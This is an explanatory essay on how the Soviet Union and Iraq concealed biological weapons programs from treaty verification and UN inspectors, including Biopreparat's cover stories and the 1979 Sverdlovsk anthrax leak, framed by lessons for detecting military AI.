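# How the Soviet Union and Iraq hid weapons programs from inspectors, and what that implies for detecting military AI

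## The two programs and the rules they broke

Biological weapons are microbes or toxins from living things, prepared to sicken or kill people, livestock or crops. Most countries have agreed never to make them. The Soviet Union and Iraq both signed that agreement and secretly made the weapons anyway. The Soviet program was by far the larger and ran through the 1970s and 1980s. Iraq built its program in the 1980s, lost a war in 1991, and then hid what it had done from United Nations inspectors for four years.

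How the two governments hid their weapons programs, and how outsiders uncovered them, now interests people who want to limit military artificial intelligence, because they face a similar problem. The software and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) are stored in files that are easy to copy, and the same system may serve both a hospital and an army.

### The treaty

The agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of biological weapons but not their possession. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, an online guide from the UN's disarmament office, lists 189 states parties and summarizes their duties. Article I commits each party never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. Other articles require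 it to destroy any it already has, not to help anyone else get them, and to enforce the ban on its own territory.

Article I of the treaty bans microbes and toxins only when their types and quantities have no preventive, protective or other peaceful justification. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine, and an army may study it to design masks and detectors. The text contains no list of forbidden agents and no limit in grams, so the same freezer of cultures can be lawful or a violation depending on what its owner intends to do with it. Article X also commits parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes.

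The BWC also has no inspectorate, and governments have never managed to add one. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations under Article V. Under Article VI it can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, and every party has promised to cooperate if the Council does. But the Soviet Union was a permanent member of the Council, so in 1980 it could have vetoed any action on a complaint against it.

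### Two programs of very different size

*Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) compares the two programs in detail. Smithson is a consultant who has visited 16 Soviet weapons facilities and interviewed more than a hundred of the scientists, as well as dozens of the UN inspectors who worked in Iraq. The dates, staff numbers, sites and agents in the table come from her account.

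| | Soviet Union | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Military research from 1928; modern program from a secret decree of 1971; official admission in 1992 | First efforts in the 1970s; restart in 1983; production from 1989; weapons destroyed in secret in 1991 |
| Staff | About 65,000, some 30,000 of them in Biopreparat | About 500 |
| Sites | 40 to 50, among them Obolensk, Koltsovo, Stepnogorsk, Sverdlovsk and the test range on Vozrozhdeniye Island | A handful, chiefly Al Muthanna, Salman Pak, Al Hakam and Al Daura |
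| Main agents | Smallpox, plague, anthrax, tularemia, glanders, Marburg virus, Venezuelan equine encephalitis | Anthrax, botulinum toxin, aflatoxin |
| Standing under the BWC | Founding party | Signatory that had not ratified by April 1991 |
| Foreign inspectors | None until British and American visits in 1991 | UN and nuclear inspectors, 1991 to 1998 |

The Soviet dates suggest that Moscow did not intend to keep the ban when it signed in 1972. The secret decree came the year before, and Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organization that carried out much of the work, dates from 1973. When the treaty came into force in 1975, a Soviet diplomat declared that his country had no biological weapons. Russia did not concede until 1992 that the Soviet Union had been in breach, and a deputy foreign minister then dated the offensive program from 1946 to March 1992. Russia has since withdrawn the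 admission. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the official Russian position is once again that no such program existed, and the archives remain closed.

The Soviet numbers are uncertain because the archives are closed. Smithson's figure of 65,000 and most of its component figures rely on Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992 and published a memoir in 1999. Alibek was well placed to know the total because he was one of very few people with access to the whole program. Security rules kept almost everyone else ignorant of work in the next laboratory, so hardly anyone could correct him. The CIA and the US Department of Defense concluded that he had exaggerated how much agent the Soviet Union made or could make in a year, though Western visitors to plants such as Stepnogorsk later found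 enormous capacity. He seems to have been wrong on at least one point. Smithson repeats his claim that Soviet planners had assigned smallpox and plague to the SS-18, a long-range missile. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who spent about a decade on their 2012 history of the program, concluded that nobody ever completed or tested such a system.

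Smithson estimated the Iraqi figure of 500 from a UN document and interviews with inspectors. Even if Alibek's total were double the true number, the Soviet program would have employed more than sixty times as many people as Iraq's.

Iraq's legal position also differed because it had signed the BWC but not ratified it, so it was not yet a full party when its plants produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in 1989 and 1990. Lawyers generally hold that a signatory has a weaker duty, which is not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Iraq most plainly broke the rules that the Security Council imposed afterwards.

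### Why a weapons plant looks like a vaccine plant

Nearly all equipment used in biology is dual-use, meaning it can serve both civilian and weapons purposes. The standard example is the fermenter, a tank in which microbes multiply under controlled conditions. Drug makers, dairies, brewers and biofuel plants all need fermenters, and so do biological weapons plants.

Iraq's program shows how close civilian and weapons production can be. Al Daura was a civilian plant that made foot-and-mouth vaccine until 1990, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who ran the weapons program, ordered it to make botulinum toxin. Al Hakam, the only site Iraq built specially for biological weapons, got its production lines from a veterinary vaccine plant and a factory that made protein for animal feed. An inspector who knew only what machines a building held would have known rather little about its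 purpose.

Biological plants are even harder to identify from above because, Smithson argues, they have few visible features that would let a satellite analyst distinguish them from thousands of ordinary ones. At Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, the bunkers were recognizable, but the contents of the factory buildings could not be determined from their appearance. Captured German files and aerial images taken in 1957 gave American analysts reason to suspect Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the Aral Sea. But in a 1965 report, analysts declined to label it a biological test site, partly because its test grids looked small compared with known chemical proving grounds. US military intelligence was still calling it a "candidate" in 1986.

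Coalition planners had to make such judgements when they bombed Iraq in January and February 1991. They looked for fences, guard towers, air defenses and heavy air-handling equipment. They correctly identified Salman Pak and Al Taji but missed Al Hakam, which stood in the desert behind considerable security, and Al Daura, which had no special guard and which they knew as a civilian plant. Al Hakam and Al Daura came through the war intact. The bombers also destroyed an infant-formula factory at Abu Ghraib that had no part in the program, and intelligence officers wrongly listed Al Kindi and Al Latifiyah as weapons producers.

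Monitors can miss a real violation, as they did at Al Hakam, or raise a false alarm about lawful activity, as they did at the infant-formula factory. With dual-use equipment, reducing one error tends to increase the other, because lawful and unlawful plants share most of their features. Analysts who accept weaker evidence will catch more weapons plants, but more lawful factories will also be bombed. Only better evidence reduces both errors, and after the war some of it came from people on the ground. At first, American photo interpreters objected when inspectors' findings contradicted their reading of the images. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led the inspections, then brought the two groups together, and the readings improved.

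### The rules imposed on Iraq

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991), adopted on 3 April, set the terms of the ceasefire. It required Iraq to accept unconditionally the destruction or removal of all its chemical and biological weapons, the facilities that supported them, and every ballistic missile with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Iraq had fifteen days to submit a declaration, a state's own account of what it holds, how much, and where.

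The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, was to check the nuclear program, and a new United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) was to check everything else. Much of UNSCOM's power came from a clause that let it inspect any site it chose, as well as those Iraq declared. Iraq accepted the resolution on 6 April. On 18 April, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraq declared some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles, and said it had no biological weapons program.

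By summer the UN Security Council had concluded that Iraq was not complying. Its *Resolution 707* (1991), adopted unanimously on 15 August, demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure" of all the banned programs. It required Iraq to give inspectors immediate and unrestricted access to any site, record or vehicle, to let them fly aircraft and helicopters anywhere in the country, and to stop moving, hiding or destroying evidence. Three weeks later, according to UNSCOM, Iraq blocked the first inspection team that tried to use helicopters.

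Then, on 11 October, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 715. It approved plans for ongoing monitoring, meaning continued checks on dual-use sites after the weapons had gone, and called for a system to track what other countries sold to Iraq. Iraq called the plans unlawful and refused to comply. The inspectors' powers were sweeping, at least on paper. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999), written for a UN panel that reviewed the whole effort, describes access "at any time" to all sites, documents and people that the inspectors judged necessary.

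To test a declaration, the inspectors drew up a material balance, which compares what a state acquired with what it can show it used, kept or destroyed. This worked fairly well for missiles: Amorim reported that UNSCOM had destroyed or otherwise accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported. But the method depends on accurate entries. Iraq claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles in 1991 with no inspector present, when the true number was 83. UNSCOM's October 1995 report, sent to the Council as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), explained that Iraq had inflated the figure to hide that it was building missile engines itself.

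Microbes are harder to count than missiles because a small culture can grow into a large stock. Inspectors can more easily track what a producer has to buy, such as growth media, the nutrients that microbes feed on. An imbalance in Iraq's accounts of its growth media eventually exposed its program. Even so, Amorim's panel held that some uncertainty is inevitable when inspectors try to prove that a whole country is free of easily hidden items, and that how much to tolerate is a political decision.

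UNSCOM also needed a complete account of Iraq's old program to know which fermenters, suppliers and technicians to watch under the new monitoring system. Anything Iraq left out of that account could go unmonitored.

### Why Iraq had reason both to disclose and to hide

Since August 1990 the UN had barred other countries from buying Iraqi goods, most importantly oil. Under paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, the ban would end once the Security Council agreed that Iraq had completed all the required actions on weapons. The paragraph offered no relief for partial compliance and set no expiry date, and any permanent member could block the Council's agreement.

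So Iraq had a strong financial reason to satisfy the inspectors, either by disclosing everything or by persuading them that it had nothing left to disclose. With full disclosure, it would have lost the equipment and expertise that, according to Smithson, it was trying to preserve for a restart after the inspectors left. Full disclosure would also have proved its April 1991 declaration false and given the Council reason to doubt all its other declarations.

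Iraqi officials treated information as something to trade. According to UNSCOM's October 1995 report, Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz offered in May to address the biological question if the inspectors would first declare the chemical, missile and nuclear files closed. In August he threatened to end all cooperation unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions by the end of the month. Pressure on Iraq did extract information, but slowly, and Iraq gave up little that it thought it could still keep secret.

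Nobody had comparable leverage over Moscow. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and a veto, it had not lost a war, and the treaty it was violating did not provide for inspectors. Until 1991 it had to hide its program from satellites and foreign readers of its scientific journals, and it ran the risk that one of its own scientists would leave the country and talk. Iraq had to hide its program from inspectors who could enter its buildings, interview staff and ask for purchase records.

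## How Biopreparat passed as a civilian industry

The Soviet leadership hid much of its new weapons work inside a civilian biotechnology industry it was building at the same time. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces both efforts to a pair of edicts. In 1971 the leadership secretly gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. In 1974 a second edict promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry, which was enough to explain why the state was suddenly building microbiology institutes.

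That reason was partly true. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who did most to win the leadership over, worked in a field that had fallen far behind the West because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Several former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and used them to gain money and influence. He is said to have remarked that the Communist Party's Central Committee would never pay for ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas allows that the quotation may be apocryphal. If the scientists were right about his motives, some of the civilian science was real, and his many Western contacts had good reason to take him for a serious biochemist.

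### Who paid and who gave the orders

In 1972 the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, set up an Interagency Science and Technology Council on Molecular Biology and Genetics under the Academy of Sciences. According to Smithson, the interagency council was secret, and it advised on and supervised all the biological weapons work. Its name sounds like that of a committee that awards research grants. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists its members as including the Academy, the Ministry of Defense, the military-industrial complex, and the ministries of health and agriculture. Biopreparat's task was to carry out the interagency council's decisions.

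Some accounts date Biopreparat to 1973 and others to 1974. Smithson and FAS's *Biopreparat* give 1973 because the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers authorized the organization that year in a joint decree. On 24 April 1974, the Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry, the agency in charge of the country's civilian microbiology plants, issued the order that created it. Two months later, Biopreparat took over existing plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk.

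Although Biopreparat officially belonged to industry, it answered to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, the army department that ran biological warfare. According to Smithson, the directorate funded Biopreparat, supplied most of its staff, supervised its work, and coordinated it with that of a dozen or so military institutes. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated arms production across the economy, drew up the work plan. In his memoir *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), Alibek recalls nearly 300 projects in the last five-year plan. Biopreparat's managers called the Ministry of Defense "the Customer".

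Biopreparat was the largest of several covers. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, nearly 50 institutes and plants worked on weapons under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences, or the health and agriculture ministries. Each ministry kept its share of the work in separate offices with their own planning committees. Officials wrote of "special problems" when they meant biological weapons. Biopreparat was also known as P.O. Box A-1063, and the 15th Directorate as P.O. Box A-1968.

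Most of Biopreparat's staff came from the army, so the cover had to extend to individuals. Alibek was a colonel, but he never wore his uniform. He carried two versions of his internal passport, the identity card that every Soviet citizen needed. One identified him as a civilian employee of Biopreparat, and the other gave his rank. He worked in the former mansion of the vodka merchant Pyotr Smirnoff, on a Moscow side street, and the KGB guarded it from the inside. A car with American diplomatic plates once stopped opposite. Its passengers got out, looked at the fence for a few moments and drove away, and the staff talked about it for days.

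### Two cover stories

Soviet officials called a prepared cover story a legend. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) describes how every secret activity had a legend that presented it as peaceful or defensive. Biopreparat had two, an open legend for the public and a closed legend for people who had seen too much to believe the open one.

Biopreparat's open legend was that it made medicines, and many of its sites did produce veterinary and pharmaceutical goods for the home market and for export. By 1988 the network controlled the Soviet Union's production of vaccines and antibiotics. FAS estimates that the staff divided about evenly between new weapons and work on cures and antidotes. At the main research institutes, however, only about 15 percent of the work was civilian. Real production was a much better cover than an empty factory would have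 been, because a plant that sells vaccines has customers, deliveries, trained microbiologists, and an ordinary reason to run fermenters day and night.

The open legend could not explain why a medicine institute kept plague behind armed guards. The closed legend explained this by claiming that the institute was working on defense against biological attack, which the BWC allows. The Soviet Union had a real defensive program, called Problem 5. Its lead agency was the anti-plague system, a network of public health institutes that protected the country from plague and other dangerous infections. If a provincial official became curious about the local Biopreparat institute, Zilinskas writes, the answer was that its research was defensive and therefore secret.

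Problem 5 worked as a cover partly because the people in it were sincere. Biopreparat scientists told Zilinskas that their colleagues in Problem 5, except possibly some institute directors, knew nothing about the offensive work on human diseases, code-named Ferment. A foreigner who met an anti-plague researcher would have heard an honest account of defensive work. The weapons scientists, however, knew all about Problem 5 and used it. Anti-plague researchers collected microbes on field expeditions and had orders to report especially virulent strains to Biopreparat and the Ministry of Defense.

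### Four levels of clearance

Smithson describes four levels of clearance inside the institutes, which determined what each scientist was told. Most recruits came from the best universities to do what looked like ordinary research, such as how a bacterium causes disease. They heard nothing about weapons, but were told not to discuss their work with the laboratory next door, which struck them as odd. At the second level, scientists were told that the United States had an aggressive weapons program and that their research was only for defense against it. At the third, they learned that the work was offensive and received an overview of selected projects. Those at the fourth and highest level learned about particular weapons and some of the connections between them. Everyone signed a secrecy pledge at each level.

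People at the two lower levels thus heard roughly the open and the closed legend, respectively, and few rose above those levels. Zilinskas reports that access to the weapons program itself required an "F clearance". At Vector, the virus institute at Koltsovo in Siberia, about 30 of 4,200 employees held one.

It is hard to say how many of the others did not know the ultimate purpose of their work. Zilinskas writes that most of the scientists, engineers and technicians did not. Smithson's interviews suggest that many suspected it. Guards at neighboring buildings made them wonder, and one scientist vomited within minutes of hearing the truth. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought that only a child could have failed to guess. These accounts are compatible, since people may prefer not to pursue a suspicion when nothing good can come of confirming it. After 1992, former staff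 also had a motive to remember knowing less than they had.

All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended KGB briefings, which gave them a reason not to ask questions. The officers claimed that the United States had a weapons program and that the Soviet Union therefore had to have one too. Some of the scientists found the briefings crude. *Pravda*, the Party newspaper, reported that the Biological Weapons Convention had come into force but did not print Article I, which bans the weapons, or Article II, which requires states to destroy them. Scientists at the military institutes learned of the treaty, but those at Biopreparat later claimed that nobody had told them about it.

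Whatever Biopreparat's staff suspected, they could prove little to an outside investigator. A lower-level researcher who fled abroad could have described only one laboratory and one microbe, and the closed legend already accounted for both. Even directors saw only part of the program. Few people knew the full scope of the work in their own institute, and Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the Politburo (the Party's top committee) and the General Staff made their decisions. When Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked former weapons scientists, after the program had ended, how the army had meant to use the weapons, the scientists could offer only educated guesses.

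### Plants on standby

Before Biopreparat existed, the Soviet Union was already building plants that made ordinary microbiological products in peacetime and could switch to weapons agents in an emergency. Construction of one such plant, at Berdsk, began in 1957, and the government ordered another, at Omutninsk, in 1958. A technical bureau founded that year kept the plants' military sections ready. A map in Alibek's memoir shows such places as reserve facilities for wartime use.

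Standby capacity leaves inspectors less to find. A government with a stockpile has to store it, guard it, and replace it as it spoils; Smithson gives the bulk smallpox a shelf life of six to twelve months. With standby plants, it needs only small seed cultures, written instructions, some trained people, and a factory that otherwise makes something else. Alibek describes a 1988 meeting where three colonels asked him how long it would take to make enough anthrax to arm a missile. He answered ten to fourteen days, starting from seed cultures in cold storage at three plants. The colonels were satisfied, because nobody expected to go to war overnight. Nobody seems to have finished the biological version of that missile, but that doesn't change the estimate of how long the anthrax would take to make.

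In addition to its standby plants, the Soviet Union kept finished agent in store at several sites in Russia, one of them near Moscow, according to Alibek and Handelman. They put the stocks at hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. Those amounts may be exaggerated, but some stocks existed, because the Politburo was discussing how to get rid of them in November 1986. Negotiators were then working on a chemical weapons treaty, which the Politburo expected to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. The Politburo set a timetable of about eighteen months for destroying the stocks and the machinery that filled munitions, but the Ministry of Defense and Biopreparat won repeated extensions into 1990.

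Accounts differ on what Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, decided in 1987. Smithson, who draws partly on Alibek, writes that Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar five-year plan for new agents and two new production facilities. Zilinskas writes that he approved a secret decree to scale the program back gradually. One of them may be mistaken, but both could be right if the leadership meant to give up the stocks and filling machines, which inspectors would recognize on sight, and keep the laboratories and factories, which had a civilian explanation.

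### Controlling what left the country

Purchases might have exposed a program of this size, but the Soviet Union avoided most of that risk. Smithson writes that the program relied mainly on domestic resources. The Ministry of Trade covertly bought some equipment and animals, the KGB obtained exotic strains of microbes, and East Germany, an ally, built the largest fermenters. Western companies therefore had few sales records that could have revealed a pattern. Iraq was far more exposed because it bought its growth media abroad.

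Publications could also have exposed the program. Censors had reviewed everything in Soviet print and broadcasting since 1922, and they had offices in the Ministry of Defense, the KGB and the Academy of Sciences. Weapons scientists who wanted to publish had to get their papers past censors, who checked for anything that might reveal secrets.

The KGB watched the scientists closely. Two KGB departments at each institute handled security and communications and kept the records, including the books of production recipes. Many of the scientists lived in closed cities that did not appear on maps, where they had good pay and access to special shops. Only a few of the most trusted could travel abroad. Smithson found that many objected to the work but thought they could not resign without extreme consequences. They could not complain to a newspaper, and the Ministry of Justice had special courts,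 judges and lawyers for any legal matter involving the program. The KGB also watched researchers outside Biopreparat. Its officers once broke into the office safe of a researcher at the anti-plague institute in Rostov and took his handwritten notes on plague genetics.

These controls kept senior scientists from defecting until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, did so in 1989. Because the system depended so heavily on keeping people in, it had few other safeguards once someone of his rank had left.

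### What Moscow told the other treaty parties

In September 1986 the BWC's parties agreed to exchange information each year, as a modest substitute for inspections. Each government would describe its laboratories with the highest level of containment and those that specialized in permitted work related to the treaty. It would also report unusual outbreaks of disease and encourage its scientists to publish and to meet foreign colleagues. Nobody was assigned to check the reports. The forms did not cover vaccine factories or past weapons programs until the parties expanded them in 1991.

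In its returns for those years, the Soviet Union acknowledged only a defensive program, giving other governments the closed legend it had prepared for junior staff and curious officials. A country that really had only a defensive program would have filed much the same returns. The exchange may have helped the deception a little, because declaring a laboratory as defensive provides an official explanation for its airlocks and guards.

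Many of the diplomats who defended these returns did not know the truth. Perhaps four people knew everything in 1990: Gorbachev, the defense minister, the head of the KGB, and Lev Zaikov, the Party secretary for the defense industry. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was not among them, but his ministry had suspicions. In May 1990, after hearing Pasechnik's account, the American and British governments protested in private. Biopreparat and the Military-Industrial Commission wrote the Soviet reply, and Alibek took it to the Foreign Ministry. According to Alibek, a deputy minister, Viktor Karpov, told him that he knew what Alibek did for a living and that nothing in the document was true.

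### The traces that remained

Some signs of the program were still visible, but they were useful to an analyst only if they were more common at weapons sites than at lawful ones, and in the Soviet Union they often were not. Heavy security is the clearest example. It raised suspicions among Biopreparat's own recruits, but the Soviet state guarded missile factories, nuclear plants and whole cities in the same way, and any government would secure a laboratory that kept plague.

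A gap in scientific publishing was a better clue, though harder to notice. The treaty permits defensive research, so a country with a large defensive program would normally publish some of it. Zilinskas points out that the Soviet literature did not describe any such program. Anti-plague scientists published some work that would have qualified, but nobody labeled it as defensive. The gap could mean that the defensive program was hiding an offensive one. But Soviet officials also kept lawful military research secret, and after Lysenko the country had few good geneticists to write papers, so the gap could have had an innocent explanation.

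Some sites had much more containment than a medicine factory needs. Smithson lists airlocks with submarine doors, negative air pressure, suits with their own air supply, isolation wards, and separate waste treatment plants. But Vector's official task from 1974 was to study dangerous viruses and develop vaccines and diagnostic tests. A laboratory that really did only that work would need all of this equipment, so it would have looked excessive only to someone who knew what the staff were doing.

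Unlike the other anti-plague institutes, the one in Volgograd had no local wild diseases to study and no field stations. It kept a large collection of the bacteria that cause glanders and melioidosis, which are mainly animal diseases and do not occur naturally in Russia. From 1983 to 1990 it supplied these bacteria to two Biopreparat institutes, one of which turned them into weapons. But Volgograd officially belonged to Problem 5, a defensive program, and such a program has good reason to study foreign diseases that an enemy might use.

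An analyst would normally try to resolve such ambiguities by combining the signs, since a guarded institute with high containment, silent scientists and exotic microbes looks worse than one with a single such feature. This did not work against the closed legend, because a secret defensive program would have all four. The signs together could show that an institute was not simply making medicines, but not that it was making weapons. The machines that filled bombs and spray tanks had no defensive use, but they stood in refrigerated bunkers, and no foreign inspector visited the Soviet sites before 1991.

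## The 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax leak and its cover story

In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked into the air from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk, and killed at least 66 people. The city, now called Yekaterinburg, is 1,400 km east of Moscow and had 1.2 million inhabitants. The leak was probably the most visible sign of the Soviet weapons program, and foreign newspapers reported it within a year. But Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and foreign scientists could not rule out that explanation until they visited the city in 1992.

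### The outbreak and the warnings about meat

Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals. Outside the body, the bacterium turns into a spore, a dormant form that can survive in soil for years. People usually catch anthrax through the skin when they handle an infected animal, and more rarely by eating infected meat or breathing in spores.

The first patients went to hospital on 4 April. Doctors diagnosed two of them with blocked intestines, operated, and found no blockage. Vladimir Nikiforov, an infectious disease specialist, arrived from Moscow on 6 April. He did not suspect anthrax at first because it usually occurs in summer, but he provisionally diagnosed it the next day, and laboratory tests soon confirmed it. This chronology comes from *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (1986), the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson's notes on his conversations with Nikiforov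 and other Soviet doctors.

From 12 April, ambulances took most suspected cases to a single hospital with separate areas for screening, intensive care and autopsies. Medical teams disinfected patients' homes and gave their families antibiotics. Fire brigades washed buildings and trees, police shot stray dogs, and clinics vaccinated about 80 percent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. Workers buried the dead in coffins with chlorinated lime, in one sector of a city cemetery. Years later, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues reconstructed these measures in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) and found that soldiers had played little or no part.

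Meanwhile, officials used newspapers, radio and posters to warn people not to buy meat from private sellers, and crews at highway checkpoints confiscated and burned uninspected meat coming from the south. *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988) reproduces a leaflet of 18 April, printed in 20,000 copies. The leaflet mentioned that anthrax has a lung form, but all its practical advice concerned animals, their products and stray dogs.

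Most of these measures would have made sense whatever the cause, since anthrax victims need careful burial even if they caught the disease from an infected animal. Local medical officials told Meselson and colleagues that the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records. That looks more suspicious, but it is not conclusive, because the Soviet Union did not publish ordinary health statistics in those years either.

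### How the meat story filled out

In mid-March 1980 the US Embassy in Moscow asked the Soviet Foreign Ministry what had happened. The ministry answered within days that anthrax had broken out naturally among livestock and people had fallen ill after eating meat sold against veterinary rules. On 24 March TASS, the state news agency, attacked the American accusations in an article called "A Germ of Lying".

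Soviet journals then published articles supporting the cover story. In May, Nikiforov and an epidemiologist, Ivan Bezdenezhnykh, described skin and intestinal cases and suggested that contaminated animal feed was the source. They did not give the number of patients or mention any deaths. In September a legal magazine, *Man and the Law*, reported the sentencing of two people who had slaughtered sick animals and sold the meat. A veterinary journal named some of the villages where livestock had died. In Statecraft's interview *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, Meselson recalled looking up the villages and noticing that four lay in a straight line. He thought at the time that a highway might explain it.

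By August 1986, when Soviet officials let Meselson come to Moscow, the doctors had a much fuller account. They said a meat plant at Aramil, a town near Sverdlovsk, had failed to sterilize a 29-ton lot of bone meal properly. Private owners had bought it in late March as animal feed, and their sheep and cows had caught anthrax and passed it on to people. The doctors counted 96 patients, 79 with intestinal anthrax and 17 with skin anthrax, and 64 deaths. They said the bacteria from the feed, the meat and the patients belonged to the same strain, although they had used only elementary tests.

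In April 1988 Nikiforov and two colleagues presented this account in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts, to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists. Nikiforov showed color photographs from autopsies, including damaged intestines. One colleague, Pyotr Burgasov, had directed the response as deputy health minister. When someone asked what the military facility in Sverdlovsk was for, Burgasov said the question should go to the Defense Ministry.

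How much these doctors knew is unclear. Olga Yampolskaya, one of those Meselson had met in Moscow, had treated patients in the intensive care unit and later co-authored the study that refuted the meat story.

### What American intelligence had

The first rumors came from Soviet émigrés. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, includes an October 1979 report in which the CIA mentioned 40 to 60 deaths and judged the evidence insufficient. In January 1980 *Possev*, a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt, described an explosion at a military site and about a thousand deaths. American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from the previous spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the defense minister, Dmitriy Ustinov.

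In March the interagency Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* concluded that the disease was probably anthrax of the lungs, that an accident at the military facility had caused it, and that the facility had held more of the agent than peaceful work could justify. Most members saw a "high probability" that a weapons program was still active there. The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks but found too little evidence of current production. Time's *Infected Meat or a Weapon?* reported that a spokesman publicly described "disturbing indications" that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

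Outsiders could not check any of this. Even the declassified version of the assessment does not identify the informants, and Wampler and Blanton describe the intelligence sources as mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. The analysts also had to explain why patients had kept arriving for six weeks, since they believed that people who inhale anthrax fall ill within days. They proposed that a cloud of spores had killed the first victims and that later ones had eaten meat from cattle the cloud had infected, so their theory, like the Soviet story, involved contaminated meat.

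The American account also contained errors that outsiders could not yet identify. In 1986, the Defense Intelligence Agency published a pamphlet that described a probable explosion, up to 10 kg of dry spores, reports of a thousand or more cases, complete military control of the city's response, and aircraft spraying disinfectant on roofs. The Soviet figure of 64 deaths turned out to be far closer to the truth.

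### Why Meselson found the meat story plausible

In 1980 the CIA asked Meselson, who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to examine its evidence. He doubted the informants because they had described no intestinal anthrax, which the theory of a second wave required. After being briefed only up to the secret level, he wrote in a letter that the accident explanation had not convinced him. An American professor who worked in Sverdlovsk in the spring of 1979 had noticed nothing unusual. This should have counted for little, because by Meselson's own account the professor arrived in mid-April, when most patients were already in hospital, and lived in a city of more than a million.

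His other reasons for finding the Soviet explanation plausible were better. Anthrax was common in the region's livestock, with 156 known outbreaks between 1949 and 1978. Contaminated sausage had apparently killed 27 people in Yaroslavl, a city northeast of Moscow, in 1927, and bone meal had spread anthrax among pigs in Ohio in 1952. Doctors can hardly tell food-borne anthrax from the airborne kind by symptoms alone. The Soviet doctors had provided a detailed account, autopsy photographs and an official report. The US government had also accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins, known as "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia, and investigators including Meselson found that the evidence did not support this.

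In 1988 Meselson called the Soviet account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks, and the next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence favored it. He also kept asking to go to Sverdlovsk, because he thought the doctors' account still needed evidence from the victims and their tissues.

Others doubted that tainted meat had caused the outbreak. In *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a memo to the CIA's deputy director, the American general Einsel (1988) pointed out that two-thirds of the patients were men, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case. Families share their meat, so he thought an accident at work explained this pattern better. The Soviet doctors replied that families saved scarce meat for whoever did the heaviest labor, and that schoolchildren ate inspected meat at school.

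The household pattern was the stronger part of Einsel's argument, but its strength depends on how many people ate the meat. The Soviet doctors estimated hundreds or even a few thousand. If a thousand people in families of three had eaten it and 79 had fallen ill at random, about six families should have had more than one patient. With three thousand people, the expected number drops to about two, and finding none would not be very surprising. Nobody has yet fully explained the age pattern, a lack of young victims.

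### What the visits found

Meselson finally got permission to visit in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and went with a team that June. He returned in August 1993. The KGB had taken the official records, so the team rebuilt the list of victims from other sources. The best source was a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate their families. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead and with nine survivors or their relatives. The team also read gravestones in the cemetery sector set aside for anthrax victims, hospital lists, and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies.

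This gave them 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. The true toll may be higher. The review *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites witnesses who put the toll at about 105, though Meselson and colleagues thought their list included most or all of the deaths.

The team designed the interviews to establish where people had been before they fell ill. It knew both the home and workplace of 66 of the 77 patients, and mapped where each of them had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven had probably been in a narrow strip about 4 km long, which ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Three of the remaining six, including a truck driver and a telephone worker, had jobs that could have taken them there.

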